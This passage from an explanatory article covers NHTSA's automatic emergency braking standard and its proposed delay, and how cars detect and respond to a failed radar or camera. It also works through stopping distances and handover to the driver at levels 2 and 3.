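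The Alliance also said it was unfair to handle false braking through recalls if the standard itself caused it. NHTSA replied that the standard doesn't require any car to brake unnecessarily, so false braking would be a design failure that the carmaker has to fix. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the outcome "a disastrous decision", according to Harris and colleagues.

NHTSA has since moved closer to the carmakers' position. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, which announced the proposed delay in November 2026, reports that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is now asking for data that neither side had in 2024, on false braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. NHTSA earlier estimated that two years of new vehicles that meet the standard would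 prevent about 720 deaths over the vehicles' lifetimes, but the delay should lead to fewer additional deaths than that because many cars will improve before the deadline.

### What a sound fallback needs

A car that relies on fusion also has to detect when one sensor stops working properly and have a plan for responding. FMVSS 127 requires a warning light if a fault or a blocked sensor prevents the braking system from meeting the standard. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define a malfunction, but the agency declined because what counts as one depends on the design. It noted that tests of such warnings typically create an obvious failure, for example by disconnecting the power. The November 2026 proposal would add procedures to check the warning.

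A radar covered in slush or turned by a degree is harder to detect than an unplugged one. Comparing it with the camera may reveal a problem without showing which sensor has it, so each sensor needs its own checks. A radar normally receives many echoes from the roadside, and a sudden drop suggests a blockage. The closing speed of those stationary objects should also match the speed measured at the wheels.

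Once the car detects which sensor has failed, it has to change its rule for braking. If it normally brakes only when both sensors agree and keeps that rule, a blocked radar will disable emergency braking. The car can instead brake based on the camera alone, which causes more false braking, or switch the function off and alert the driver. A neural network that combines both sensors needs to be trained for sensor failure, or it may do worse than a detector built for the camera alone.

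A lower speed also helps. Suppose that without radar, the car can identify a stopped vehicle with confidence only from 40 metres away. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from speeds up to about 46 mph. At motorway speed, the car would have to slow down as soon as it lost the radar, but gently enough for the traffic behind.

Then someone or something has to take over. At level 2, the driver should already be watching, but the Ford crashes showed that a monitoring system can classify a distracted driver as attentive. At level 3, the driver may be doing something else. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, except after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and it has to drive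 that distance safely using its remaining sensors.

A driverless car that loses a sensor can't hand over control to anyone in the vehicle. It has to reach a safe place using its remaining sensors, because stopping in its lane on a dark motorway would make it the kind of obstacle that the Fords failed to detect.
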